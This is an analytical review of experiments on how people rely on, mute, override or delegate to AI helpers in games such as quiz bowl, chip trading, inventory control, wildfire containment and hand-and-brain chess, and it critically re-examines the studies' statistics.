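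Keeping an answer that one AI supported was usually a good decision, although Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. At least one AI agreed with 604 of the teams' right first answers in the preprint. The two AIs agreed with each other in at most 421 of these cases, so in at least 183 one AI supported the right answer and the other opposed it. In 31 other cases, one AI supported the team's wrong answer and the other AI was right. A team that always kept its answer in these split cases would therefore have been right about six times as often as it was wrong. Some of the 20 errors came from following this sensible rule, and teams would have needed a way to recognise the exceptions to avoid them.

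Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right when both parties make the same mistakes. A misleading clue can lead people and AIs to the same wrong answer, and several of the agents were built on the same models. Agreement between two AIs may therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between two people who reached their answers separately.

Teams nevertheless treated agreement between their AIs as a strong sign that an answer was right. They switched 82% of the time when both gave the same right answer, but only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even if one was right. Of the answer changes that Gor and colleagues analysed, 54.8% followed an answer that both AIs gave, and all of these were right. This perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because, according to the preprint, the analysis leaves out every case where the team's first answer and both AI answers were wrong.

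Gor and colleagues write that over-reliance rose above 10% when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. The preprint's breakdown contradicts this, because no team gave up a right answer when the AIs agreed with each other. The 12.9% in the table comes from cases where neither AI agreed with the team, and every error among them occurred when the AIs also disagreed with each other.

The pandemic game suggests that people may also trust an AI more if it makes choices like theirs. In a second experiment with 20 new participants, Nijjar and colleagues added an AI that imitated the average human player from the first experiment. Participants gave it a median trust rating of 75%, compared with 65% for the original AI, but their teams performed worse with it. Most people started by giving each city an amount that matched the severity of its outbreak, although larger amounts often worked better. Those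 who played with the original AI gradually learned to give more, while those with the human-like AI kept their first strategy. Participants may also have trusted the human-like AI more because it performed more consistently than the original, which did poorly when there were many cities.

### Explanations

An explanation can help a player find an AI's mistake, as the wrong arithmetic behind the carbon answer could have, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* summarises experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

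To find out what convinced the quiz teams, Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each AI explanation. They then tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether the team chose the AI's answer.

| Feature of the explanation | Accuracy in predicting a right answer | Accuracy in predicting the team's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Shows understanding of the question | 76% | not among the best predictors |
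| Cites specific clues as evidence | 74% | 58% |
| Contains quotation marks | not among the best predictors | 70% |
| Resembles the question in meaning | not among the best predictors | 66% |

Teams seem to have paid attention to quotations and familiar wording, which were poor signs of a right answer. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the teams because the language model GPT-4o rated how well each explanation showed understanding and used evidence, and it may have given higher ratings to answers it identified as right. The figures for the teams' choices also cover only 90 cases, while those for the AI's correctness cover 3,720.

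Citing specific clues was the only feature among the ten best predictors of both. Teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited clues from the question. In one online match, an agent called Magicarp gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, while another agent, System 1, gave a different answer with 80% confidence. After reading the explanations, a player said System 1's citation was more trustworthy because it came from the question itself. The team switched to System 1's answer, which was right.

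Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, so the 12% may not be the effect of citing clues. An agent may find it easier to cite clues on questions it can answer, and such questions may also be easier for people to check. An experiment to isolate the effect would need to show players different explanations for the same answer. A wrong answer can also come with a real quotation, so players would still have to check whether the quoted clue supports the answer.

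### Past record

The teams knew nothing about the agents at first, but learned from watching them play. In the in-person tournament, the teams' rankings of the agents when picking them had a correlation of 0.76 with the points the agents earned. Online, the correlation was 0.57, which is not statistically significant with only eight agents.

Teams also seem to have become better at using the agents' answers. Over the rounds of bonus questions, teams' inaccuracies fell from 28% to 18%. When the two AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 87.5%. Learning is a plausible reason, but its effect is hard to separate from other changes, since each round had a different theme and weaker teams dropped out in the knockout matches at the end of the tournaments. The initial 27.1% is also well below the 50% expected from choosing at random, which suggests that the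 early questions were unusually misleading.

An AI with a good record can still be unreliable on some subjects, and teams took this into account by muting their AIs up to 30% more often on difficult topics such as music and spatial reasoning. They let the AIs answer on literature and military history, where the AIs did well. An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team would mute it.

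Muting requires a different judgement from adopting an answer, since the team must decide whether the AI's future answers will help. Bargaining games in which an AI negotiates on a player's behalf involve a similar decision. If an AI buzzes early and is right with probability p, its expected score is

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5,

which is positive whenever p is above one-third. In the tournaments, 29.4% of AI buzzes were wrong, compared with 20.0% of human buzzes, so a typical AI buzz earned points. But an AI that buzzes first also takes away its human team-mates' chance to answer, and a wrong answer costs the team its chance at the bonus question.

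Eight of the nine teams earned more tossup points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active. They achieved 79% of the best possible gain, which Gor and colleagues calculated for an imaginary team that knows all the questions and AI answers in advance. The ninth team was strong but muted too much. These gains are estimates because nobody knows whether a human would have answered correctly if the AI had not buzzed.

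Teams muted too late in 73% of cases, too early in 18% and at the best moment in 9%. Early decisions came 9.8 questions too soon on average. Gor and colleagues also report that the average decision came 3.4 questions too early, but this is inconsistent with their other figures. If 18% of decisions were 9.8 questions early and the rest were on time or late, the average would be at most about 1.8 questions early.

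Gor and colleagues interpret late muting as over-reliance, but some delay is unavoidable. A real team has to see an agent make mistakes before it can know that the agent is bad, while the imaginary team can mute it before the first one. Waiting also makes sense because a team cannot reverse its decision during the game. Teams achieved a large share of the possible gain, which suggests that most delays did little harm.

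### Blame after delayed results

After a wrong buzz, players can see immediately which agent made the mistake. In many games, however, a loss results from a long series of decisions, and more than one adviser may have contributed to it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem with a naval game. Each player had five aircraft to defend their own aircraft carrier and attack the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, an adviser called DefenseAI suggested how many aircraft to use for defence, and another, OffenseAI, suggested how many to use for attack. The player had 30 seconds to decide. Aircraft worked for only two minutes after launch, so a player who sent them all out early had none left later.

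The players who scored best sent out their defending aircraft late and gradually, but DefenseAI wrongly recommended launching several at once as soon as enemies arrived. The timing of the attack mattered less, so a player who lost by following both advisers would have gained most by changing the defence. Yet players who kept the same defensive strategy often switched from an early attack to a late one after bad results, and tended to keep the same timing after good results. Their mistake was to correct the less important decision and leave the defence unchanged.

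Parakh and Feigh suggest that players took a loss as a sign of weak defence and delayed their attack to keep aircraft in reserve. This is plausible, but the experiment provides only indirect evidence of what players blamed for their losses. The researchers asked the 26 players about each adviser's mistakes after every game but did not analyse the answers, so the players may not have blamed OffenseAI at all. Difficulty also varied between games, so some bad scores were due more to stronger enemies than to poor decisions.

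The experiment also cannot show that the delay caused the problem, because every player had delayed results and two advisers. A comparison would need some players who saw the effect of each decision immediately, or who had only one adviser. The statistical evidence is also limited, because the regression results imply that the main analysis of attack timing covered only 27 pairs of consecutive games. That analysis also appears to have combined pairs in which players kept the same timing with pairs in which they changed it, so the significant result may mean only that bad games more often began with an early attack.

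### Expecting too much from an unfamiliar helper

Players may also misjudge an AI before they have seen much of its play. *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (Gurney, Miller and Pynadath, 2023) analysed data from 397 people who searched for the best combination of two dials. Each dial had 24 settings, giving 576 combinations, and participants learned the value of a combination only by trying it. They could stop at any time and earned more for a better result. After two searches alone, they did two more with an AI that controlled the right-hand dial. They knew the AI would help but not how it worked.

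Participants tried about 30 combinations over two searches with the AI, compared with 43 alone, and scored about 3% lower. They explored new areas about as often as before, but spent less effort improving on good combinations they had found. Gurney and colleagues suggest that participants expected the AI to do this for them.

The decline depended on how the game presented the score. Half the participants tried to gain points and the others tried to reduce a loss in an otherwise identical task. With the AI, participants in the loss version tried about 20 fewer combinations and scored significantly worse. Those in the gain version tried about six fewer and scored about the same as before. The helper was the same in both versions, so the difference came from how people responded to it. Part of the larger drop in the loss version may reflect a higher starting point, because those participants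 had searched more when alone.

Too much trust is only one possible explanation for the lower scores. The AI compared two combinations each time the participant submitted a setting, so the pair did not necessarily search less when the participant tried fewer settings. The AI also sometimes accepted a worse combination, especially early in the search, to avoid getting stuck at a merely good one. Participants no longer controlled both dials, which may have made small improvements harder even if they did not expect the AI to make them.

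## Who decides: advice, critique, limited menus and delegation

In most of the experiments so far, the AI proposed a move and the player decided what to do with it. Designers can also divide the decision in other ways. In Connect Four, for example, an AI adviser recommends the fifth column before the player drops a disc, while an AI critic comments after the player has picked the third column. A system that limits the menu blocks every column except the third and the fifth. A delegate chooses a column and drops the disc without asking the player.

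| Arrangement | Who starts | Who can veto | Where errors enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The AI | The human | The human accepts a bad suggestion, or refuses or spoils a good one |
| Critique | The human | The human, who may ignore the criticism | The human drafts a bad move and keeps it, or changes a good one after bad criticism |
| Limited menu | The AI, by removing options | The AI, since the human cannot restore a removed option | The AI removes the best move, or the human picks a poor one from those left |
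| Delegation | The AI, once the human hands over | Nobody, until the human takes back control | The AI makes a bad move, or the human hands over at the wrong time |

Engineers have long ranked such arrangements by how much they leave to the machine. In a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea equipment, Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale from full human control to full machine autonomy, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens developed further in 2000. On this scale, a computer that narrows the options counts as less autonomous than one that suggests a single option. But the right to refuse matters as much as the number of options, because a player who may reject a single suggestion has more freedom than one who must choose between two permitted moves.

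### A trading game with three kinds of help

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared advice, critique and delegation in a single bargaining game. The 243 participants played online in 81 groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours.

On each turn, one player offers some chips of one colour in exchange for some of another. The other two accept or decline without seeing each other's reply. If both accept, a random draw decides which of them makes the trade. Each player makes three offers, so the game lasts nine turns. Players earn a bonus based on their surplus, which is how much the value of their chips has risen.

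Suppose one player values red chips at 30 cents and blue chips at 60, while another values red at 50 and blue at 40. If the first player trades a red chip for the second player's blue one, the first gains 30 cents and the second gains 10. That swap creates 40 cents of joint surplus, and a seven-for-seven swap creates $2.80. With only three offers each, players who propose small trades miss much of the possible gain.

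Zhu and colleagues measured a group's surplus as a share of what it could have gained through ideal trades. In an earlier experiment without AI, groups averaged 0.537, partly because people favoured cautious trades and equal swaps. Simulated groups of only AI agents averaged 0.595.

Each group in the new experiment played three games, one with each kind of help, in random order:

- The Advisor recommended an offer, or a reply to someone else's offer, and gave a reason. The player could accept or change it.
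- The Coach commented on an offer or reply that the player had already drafted. The player could revise the draft or leave it.
- The Delegate made the offer or reply. The player could read its reasons but could not change or stop it.

All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same strategic instructions. Players decided on every turn whether to use the AI, and the others in the group could not see who had used it. The researchers did not tell players that the AI was better at the game than people.

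### Preferences and earnings

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44.0% | 15.2% | 19.3% |
| Players who used it for at least one offer | 72.0% | 61.7% | 64.6% |
| Share of offers made with it | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Group surplus compared with no AI | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |

The remaining 21.4% of players wanted no AI. More than twice as many players preferred the Advisor as preferred the Delegate, but only access to the Delegate significantly raised the group's surplus, from 0.537 to about 0.62 (p = 0.033).

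The evidence for the preference is much stronger than the evidence for the gain. Testing three kinds of help makes a significant result by chance more likely, and correcting for this raises the Delegate's p-value to 0.10. The comparison groups without AI also came from the earlier experiment. Zhu and colleagues checked that the rules, pay and recruitment were the same, but they did not randomly assign people to play with or without AI.

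The figure of +0.084 is the effect of offering the Delegate to a group, whether or not anyone in it used it. For an individual player, the offer was worth 0.028, on top of an average of 0.179 without AI. Zhu and colleagues then estimated the effect of use by dividing by the share of players who used the Delegate:

0.028 / 0.646 = 0.043.

This would be correct if having the Delegate available made no difference to players who didn't use it. But it can affect them in a trading game, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, because one player's offers change what everyone else can gain. Players who used the Delegate averaged 0.201, only 0.022 above the figure without AI, while players in the same games who never used it for an offer averaged 0.218. Players chose whether to use it, so these averages don't show what delegating was worth either, but they make it hard to accept 0.043 as the gain from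 delegating an offer.

### The human filter

Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's advantage to a "human filter". The AI's offers tended to be better than people's own. The Delegate sent them to the other players unaltered, but with the Advisor and the Coach they had to pass through a person first. Players changed 29.4% of the offers they requested from the Advisor. About half of these changes made the trade smaller, and 37.1% made it larger. Only 30.5% of players who consulted the Coach about an offer changed it afterwards, and players kept 96% of their initial decisions to accept or reject someone else's offer.

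Some players may have left a draft offer unchanged because the Coach approved of it, but Zhu and colleagues count unchanged drafts as ignored feedback.

The published averages allow a rough check of how much the filter explains. Multiplying the number of accepted trades by their average joint surplus gives the total that each kind of offer produced:

| | Trades from AI-assisted offers | Their total surplus | Trades from unassisted offers | Their total surplus |
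|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 158 | 506 | 157 | 420 |
| Coach | 157 | 455 | 200 | 549 |
| Delegate | 160 | 526 | 186 | 578 |

The filter fits the Coach's results reasonably well. Surplus was about 100 higher in Delegate games than in Coach games, and about 70 of that difference came from AI-assisted offers.

This explanation fits the Advisor's results badly. Delegate games produced about 178 more than Advisor games, but AI-assisted offers account for only about 20 of that difference. The rest, nearly nine-tenths, came from offers that people made without any help. Players' changes to the Advisor's suggestions cannot have directly lowered the value of these unassisted offers, and players did not use the Advisor less than the Delegate.

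Groups without any humans did not do best, as they should have if human involvement only reduced the surplus. The simulated AI groups averaged 0.595, slightly less than the 0.62 of groups with access to the Delegate, where players made about half of the offers themselves. That gap is small enough to be chance. In a supplementary analysis, Zhu and colleagues also found no sign that players earned more when they, or the others in their group, used the AI for more offers.

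One alternative explanation is that the Advisor made people harder to trade with. Players who used it accepted 40.3% of offers, compared with 49.8% for those who did not. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Advisor's reasoning may have led players to apply stricter standards. A player who holds out for a better deal may lose a trade that would have benefited both sides.

Time pressure may also have favoured the Delegate. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond. Players using the Coach took 35 to 40 seconds to draft an offer, wait for comments and revise it, while those who delegated had nothing left to do once the AI had answered. A faster model could therefore narrow the gap between the three kinds of help even if people treated its suggestions as they do now.

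### Gains for players who never used the AI

In Delegate games, players who never used the AI for an offer earned 21.6% more surplus than players in the earlier experiment without AI. Zhu and colleagues describe the Delegate as a "market maker" whose better offers also benefited the other players. If they are right, there is less reason to worry that an AI negotiator enriches its user at everyone else's expense.

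The evidence for this benefit is weak. The difference is not statistically significant before correction (p = 0.054) or after it (p = 0.16). The people who refused to delegate may have done well because they were better bargainers.

The Advisor games support this second explanation. They contained almost as many trades from AI-assisted offers, and these trades were worth almost as much. Yet players who ignored the Advisor earned slightly less than players in the earlier experiment, when they should have gained too if good offers from an AI were enough to help everyone. Zhu and colleagues conclude that self-selection probably explains at least part of the 21.6%.

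Players also did not know when an offer came from an AI. If they had known, they might have bargained more defensively, and any benefit to them could have disappeared.

### Reasons to keep control

The players who preferred the Advisor were not necessarily mistaken, because little money was at stake. Players' bonuses averaged $4.50, and the difference in individual surplus between Delegate and Advisor games was worth roughly 60 cents of that. Someone who enjoys bargaining could reasonably give up 60 cents to keep doing it. Players had also tried each kind of help in only one game, so luck could easily have hidden the difference from them.

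Surplus also doesn't measure some things that matter in longer relationships. A one-for-one swap looks fair, and a negotiator who expects to meet the same people again may value a reputation for fairness more than a slightly larger gain today. The AI's instructions were only to secure the largest possible surplus by the end of the game and to avoid very small trades, such as one chip for one chip. Those instructions suit a nine-turn game with anonymous strangers, but they give no weight to reputation. At work, people also have to answer for a deal that goes wrong, including one that an AI made on their behalf.

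Players who wanted no AI at all rated their confidence in playing well at 3.63 out of 5 on average before the games, compared with 4.00 to 4.25 among players who preferred one of the three kinds of help, so unusual confidence does not explain their choice. Distrust may have mattered more, since one of them wrote that they did not trust AI and could make better decisions alone. The preference for the Advisor over the Delegate fits a 2018 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could modify its answers, even slightly.

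Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise they call bounded delegation. Before delegating, a player would set a minimum gain, a maximum number of chips per trade and any colours the AI must not offer. The AI would then announce each trade and carry it out after, for example, 15 seconds unless the player vetoed it. This would give players finer control than the quiz teams, which could only mute an AI. Zhu and colleagues have not tested their proposal, and they warn that players who feel obliged to check every trade would lose much of the benefit of delegating.

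### An inventory game with the opposite result

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, also varied how much authority people had, and found that people did best when they kept the final decision. In their game, a player manages the stock of one product. Each period, the player orders units, some of which may take several periods to arrive, and then sees how many customers wanted to buy. Sales earn money, unsold stock costs money, and customers who find the product out of stock do not come back for it. The score is total profit as a share of what a manager would earn by meeting all demand without ever holding unsold stock.

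A standard formula recommends an order based on past demand and the promised delivery time. A language model given this recommendation can depart from it, for example because the product is swimwear and summer is ending. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played with three combinations of these tools, each on a different product. Baek and colleagues also ran the tools on the same products without people.

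| Who recommends | Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | The human | 0.466 |
| The language model, using the formula | The human | 0.534 |
| The human, through written guidance every four periods | The language model, using the formula | 0.464 |
| Nobody | The formula | 0.376 |
| The formula | The language model | 0.482 |

In an experiment with preregistered hypotheses, Baek and colleagues found that people who made the final decision with a language model's advice scored significantly higher than people who could only guide the model (p = 0.00012). Written guidance had no visible benefit, since the model scored at least as well without it.

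Changes to the AI's recommendation may have reduced surplus in the chip game, but here they raised profits, probably because people noticed things the AI had not accounted for. For one product, some orders never arrived. The formula kept counting them as incoming stock, so it ordered too little. The language model could have detected this but did not always. Participants responded by ordering more than it recommended in the later periods. They also ordered fewer units of a blazer than the model recommended during the summer, and more as autumn approached.

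Participants who could only give guidance sometimes noticed the same changes in demand, but they had to wait for the next pause, describe the problem in writing and hope the model drew the right conclusion. By then, several orders might already have gone wrong. Baek and colleagues note that a stronger model, or a better way for people to pass on what they know, could narrow the gap or even reverse it.

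The two experiments also tested different kinds of delegation. Players in the chip game could hand over one offer and make the next one themselves, whereas participants in the inventory game could not take back control. Chip game players also dealt with other people, whose ideas of fairness affected which offers they would accept. In the inventory game nobody had to agree to an order, so participants had no social reason to depart from the AI's advice. The best arrangement therefore seems to depend on whether people's changes correct the AI's mistakes or add new ones. Neither experiment shows whether this holds for other games, since Zhu and colleagues used one bargaining game and Baek and colleagues used three products.

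### Whether to discuss before or after seeing the AI's answer

A team that keeps the final decision must still choose when to look at the AI's answer. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues studied this with 19 logic puzzles. Forty-six master's students worked alone or in teams of four. The AI was a simulation with prepared answers, 13 of which were correct (68.4%). The first nine were correct so that participants would come to trust the AI before it made a mistake.

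Everyone began each puzzle by answering privately within a minute. After that, the procedure differed:

- AI-first teams saw the AI's answer and then had two minutes to discuss it and decide.
- Group-first teams discussed the puzzle for one minute and agreed on an answer. They then saw the AI's answer and had one more minute to decide.
- People working alone saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to decide.

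| | Right before any discussion or AI help | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first teams | 57.9% | 78.9% |
| Group-first teams | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| People working alone with the AI | not stated | 69.1% |

The first column for teams combines the members' private answers, with more weight for those who were more confident.

The AI-first teams finished about four percentage points ahead, but they had started about eight points ahead, so their final lead is no evidence that seeing the AI's answer first helped them. Group-first teams relied on the AI less. They switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one less often, but they also kept more wrong answers when the AI was right.

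Natali and colleagues suspect that discussing a puzzle first commits a team to its answer. That is plausible, but the group-first teams also had only half as long to consider the AI's answer. The researchers also measured reliance from the answer agreed in discussion for group-first teams, but from the combined private answers for AI-first teams. Discussion gives a team a chance to correct some of its mistakes, so the two groups' reliance rates are not directly comparable.

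The group-first teams' results do allow discussion and AI advice to be examined separately. Their combined private answers contained 38 errors. Discussion reduced these to 32, and the stage with the AI's answer reduced them to 19. The AI stage removed about twice as many errors as the first discussion, but it also gave the teams an extra minute to talk. All these numbers are small. Natali and colleagues report six teams, although their statistics are consistent with seven. Neither kind of team did significantly better than the AI's own 68.4%.

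### Choosing from a narrowed menu

With advice or critique, players have to judge when the AI is right, which is difficult, as the previous sections showed. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, avoided this by having the AI remove the moves it rated as bad and letting the player choose among the rest. Hand-and-brain chess limits the options similarly, since one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with it.

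In their game, a fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. On each turn the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, and the fire may then spread from the other burning tiles to their neighbours. A burning tile left alone burns out after three turns. The score is the number of healthy tiles at the end. A neural network rates every burning tile by how useful it would be to extinguish it, and the game fades out the tiles the player may not choose.

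To build the menu, the system rescales the ratings on each turn so that the best tile has 1 and the worst has 0. A tile stays on the menu if

rating + W ≥ 1 − ε,

where W is a small random bonus and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much freedom the player has. Suppose that five tiles have ratings of 1, 0.95, 0.88, 0.40 and 0, and ignore the bonus. With ε = 0.10, the player can choose between the first two. With ε = 0.15, the third joins them. With ε = 1, every tile is available, and with ε = 0 the AI in effect makes the move.

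This rule makes the menu longer when the AI rates several moves about equally and shorter when one stands out, so the player's judgement has the most influence when the AI's ratings give little reason to prefer one move.

The researchers had 1,600 people play ten games each, with different values of ε. Players did best with menus set at an ε of about 0.1, losing roughly 30% fewer tiles than players who could choose freely and 2.3% fewer than the AI playing alone. These figures imply that the AI alone lost about 28% fewer tiles than unaided players, so most of the improvement came from the AI's strength. But players with the menus still did better than the AI, without having to judge when to trust it.

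The 2.3% may be a slight overestimate. Straitouri and colleagues tried dozens of values of ε and reported results for the best ones, and the highest of many averages is usually partly due to luck. They reduced this problem by combining games with ε between 0.08 and 0.12 when they tested the difference, which was significant.

Two further comparisons would show why the menus worked. Showing other players the same menus but leaving them free to ignore them would test whether the restriction was necessary. Having a computer pick at random from each menu would measure how much the players' judgement added.

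Finding a good value of ε for a new game requires testing values on people, which is expensive. Straitouri and colleagues therefore developed a search method that starts with a few widely spaced values, drops the ranges that do clearly worse and halves the rest. It works if a small change in ε can cause only a small change in the score, which the random bonus W guarantees. But this guarantee is very loose. With the wildfire game's settings, the proven limit on how fast the score can change is above one million per unit of ε, although a player can lose at most 100 tiles. The researchers used 150 instead. In simulations with the recorded games, the search found good values with fewer games than testing 100 evenly spaced ranges equally often.

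A menu prevents many of the mistakes players would otherwise make, but it also prevents them from making the right move when the AI has removed it. A player who can see that a faded tile is about to set fire to a dense part of the forest cannot choose it. Straitouri and colleagues also used the same ε in every position, even though the AI's ratings may be much less reliable in some positions than in others.

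Short lists can pass on the AI's mistakes in other tasks too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's top two answers to 122 low-confidence questions. This made them considerably more accurate on the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly, but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76 it had got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people worked on parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. Designers who want people to catch an AI's mistakes may therefore do better to ask them about part of a question than to show them a short list of the AI's answers.

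### One game company's rules

The publisher of a competitive game may also limit how far a tool can decide for a player. In Riot Games' *Teamfight Tactics*, players assemble teams of characters that then fight automatically. Riot's *Developer API Policy* for the game rules out apps that "dictate player decisions". A tool may give a fixed recommendation before a game starts, and the player may keep it on screen throughout. The tool may not tell the player what to do by adapting its recommendations to what happens during the game.

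Tools may also highlight important decisions and offer several choices, as long as they leave the decision to the player. Riot Games' general policy for developers, last updated in March 2025, includes the same rule. Riot Games' *Third Party Applications*, written for players, objects to programs that act or draw conclusions for them during play.

These rules prohibit delegation and most live advice, but Riot encourages analysis after a game. They would allow a menu of several good strategies prepared in advance, but not one that changed with the state of the game, as the menu in the wildfire experiment did.

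Riot objects to such tools because it wants competitors to have the same information and players to keep learning, which it calls protecting "the learning curve". These reasons have little to do with whether the tools lead to better decisions. A tool that reliably chose better moves than its user would be more objectionable on both grounds.

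## Sharing the play itself: split turns and separate moves

A Connect Four player can ignore every suggestion, and a player in the chip-trading game can leave an entire offer to the AI. In other games both partners have to act, either by each taking part of every turn or by making separate moves. The player then has to cope with whatever the AI does.

### One turn in hand-and-brain chess

In ordinary hand-and-brain chess, two people play each colour. According to Chess.com's guide *Hand And Brain*, the "brain" names one of the six kinds of piece, and the "hand" makes a legal move with a piece of that kind. The brain may not give the hand any other hint.

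Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, paired a human with an AI on the white side. Players normally keep one role for the whole game, but here the human chose a role at the start of every turn:

- As the hand, the player waits for the AI to name a piece. If the AI highlights the rook, the player may move either rook to any legal square but may not move a bishop, even if the bishop has a better move.
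- As the brain, the player clicks on a kind of piece, such as the pawn. The AI then decides which pawn to move and where, and plays the move.

The hand must move the piece the brain names but chooses the move, and the brain cannot veto that choice. How much each decides depends on the position. White has 20 legal first moves, 16 with pawns and four with knights, so the hand can choose from four moves if the brain names the knight and 16 if it names the pawn.

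*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), a study of AI partners trained to suit weaker players, distinguishes four possible outcomes of a turn. Suppose the brain wants to open by moving a knight to f3 and says "knight".

| What the hand would have played alone | What the hand plays | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Knight to f3 | Knight to f3 | Agreement |
| Knight to c3 | Knight to c3 | Blindsiding |
| Pawn to e4 | Knight to f3 | Correction |
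| Pawn to e4 | Knight to c3 | Disagreement |

A correction is the only case in which naming the piece makes the hand switch to the move the brain wanted. In a disagreement, naming the piece changes the hand's move, but not to the one the brain wanted. In blindsiding, it has no effect because the hand was going to move a knight anyway.

### Why players change roles

The 21 players in Nargund and colleagues' experiment came from a chess club and had ratings from 400 to 2200. Their partner was Maia, an engine trained to predict human moves, including mistakes. The researchers set Maia to 1500 Elo, the strength of an intermediate club player, and told players that their partner was an AI but not how strong it was. After practising on four positions, each player played one full game against a bot close to their own rating.

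The same partner was therefore much stronger than some players and much weaker than others. By the Elo formula, a 1500-rated engine would score more than 99% of the points against a player rated 400, but only about 2% against one rated 2200. The group's average results combine players who had good reason to defer to Maia with players who had good reason not to.

Before the experiment, 13 of the 21 players said they would rather be the brain, who names the piece, when their partner had a similar or lower rating. With a partner rated more than 100 points higher, 14 preferred to be the hand. They apparently considered naming the piece the more important half of the turn and wanted the stronger player to do it. Many also said in interviews that naming the piece gave them more control.

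Players made 1,167 moves, 609 as the hand and 558 as the brain. They kept their previous role on 762 moves and switched on 405, or about 35%. Players choosing roles at random would switch half the time, so these players tended to keep their role, but not very strongly.

Players often chose to be the hand when they had too many options, particularly in the opening, because the AI's choice of piece shortened the list. They chose to be the brain to protect a valuable piece or give the AI fewer chances to blunder. One player adopted this strategy after an early move by the AI lost them a knight. Another chose to be the hand on a turn with an obvious answer, to test whether the AI would notice that a piece was in danger.

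Under time pressure, one player chose to be the hand to have less to think about, while another chose to be the brain because the AI would finish the move quickly.

Some players looked for intentions behind the AI's moves. One became convinced that it was deliberately playing worse as the game went on, although Maia's strength was fixed and it makes mistakes because it imitates people. Another kept relying on it because they thought it might see further ahead than they did.

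### What happens before and after a switch

A webcam tracked where players looked from the opponent's move until they chose their own role. Their gaze ranged more widely before a switch. Gaze entropy, which is higher when a person looks at more places and more evenly among them, averaged 5.04 before switches and 4.78 at other times. The vertical spread of their gaze averaged 633 pixels before switches and 563 at other times. Both differences are statistically significant but small compared with the normal variation from turn to turn. The standard deviation of gaze entropy was about 1.6, so a widely spread gaze on any one turn is weak evidence that a switch is coming.

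In *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, Yang described an earlier version of the study in which eight players switched more in complex positions. The version with 21 players did not confirm this. It measured complexity by fragility, a score for how critical a position is, and fragility was not significantly higher before a switch than before other turns (p = 0.126).

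Moves were weaker after a switch. The researchers measured how much each move worsened Stockfish's evaluation of the position, in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns), excluding positions that one side had already clearly won. The average loss was 78.9 centipawns on turns with a switch and 59.9 on turns without one. After adjusting for differences between players, the expected loss was 29% higher with a switch (p = 0.005).

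This correlation does not show that switching made the moves worse. A player may switch because a position is confusing, and people make more mistakes in confusing positions whatever their role. The fragility scores don't support this explanation, but a position can be confusing without being critical. Players may also switch after the AI has spoiled their plan, and the AI's move could then explain both the switch and the weak move that follows.

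Each move is also partly the AI's. A player who switches to the hand role must move the piece Maia names, and one who switches to the brain role must accept the move Maia chooses. An error could come from either partner, or from two reasonable choices that do not fit together, as when the brain names a knight for an attack that the hand does not see.

Nargund and colleagues suggest that choosing a role takes up attention that players need for the move. One player described being the brain as "double thinking", because they had to choose a piece and also work out what the AI would do with it. Researchers could test whether switching roles causes weak moves by telling players, on randomly chosen turns, to keep or change their role.

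### Predicting a switch

Nargund and colleagues also trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to predict switches while players were still thinking. It scored each second of thinking time, and every second with a score above a certain threshold counted as a predicted switch. Two measures describe its accuracy at a given threshold:

precision = correct predictions of a switch / all predictions of a switch

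recall = correct predictions of a switch / all seconds that preceded a switch.

Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision by adding false alarms. The area under the precision–recall curve summarises this trade-off by averaging precision over all levels of recall. The area is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0.39 here for one that assigns scores at random, because 39% of the seconds came from turns on which the player switched.

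At the threshold the researchers used, the classifier caught 56% of the seconds that preceded a switch, but half of its predicted switches were false alarms. An AI partner that offered to change roles whenever the classifier predicted a switch would therefore be wrong about half the time.

The 39% baseline is higher than the share of turns with a switch because longer turns contribute more seconds. The published counts imply that players thought for about 6.8 seconds before switching and 5.7 seconds before keeping their role.

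Nargund and colleagues' comparisons suggest that gaze did not contribute strongly to the predictions, although they write that it did. A version that used only the chess position reached 0.51, while one that used only gaze and timing reached 0.42, barely above the baseline. The full version reached 0.56, but it also included the player's earlier role choices, so even that improvement may owe little to gaze.

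The version that used only the position succeeded, which means that players switched more in some kinds of position than in others, even though fragility did not capture the difference. People and Maia may also play worse in those positions, which could help explain the weak moves after switches.

### Winning and trust

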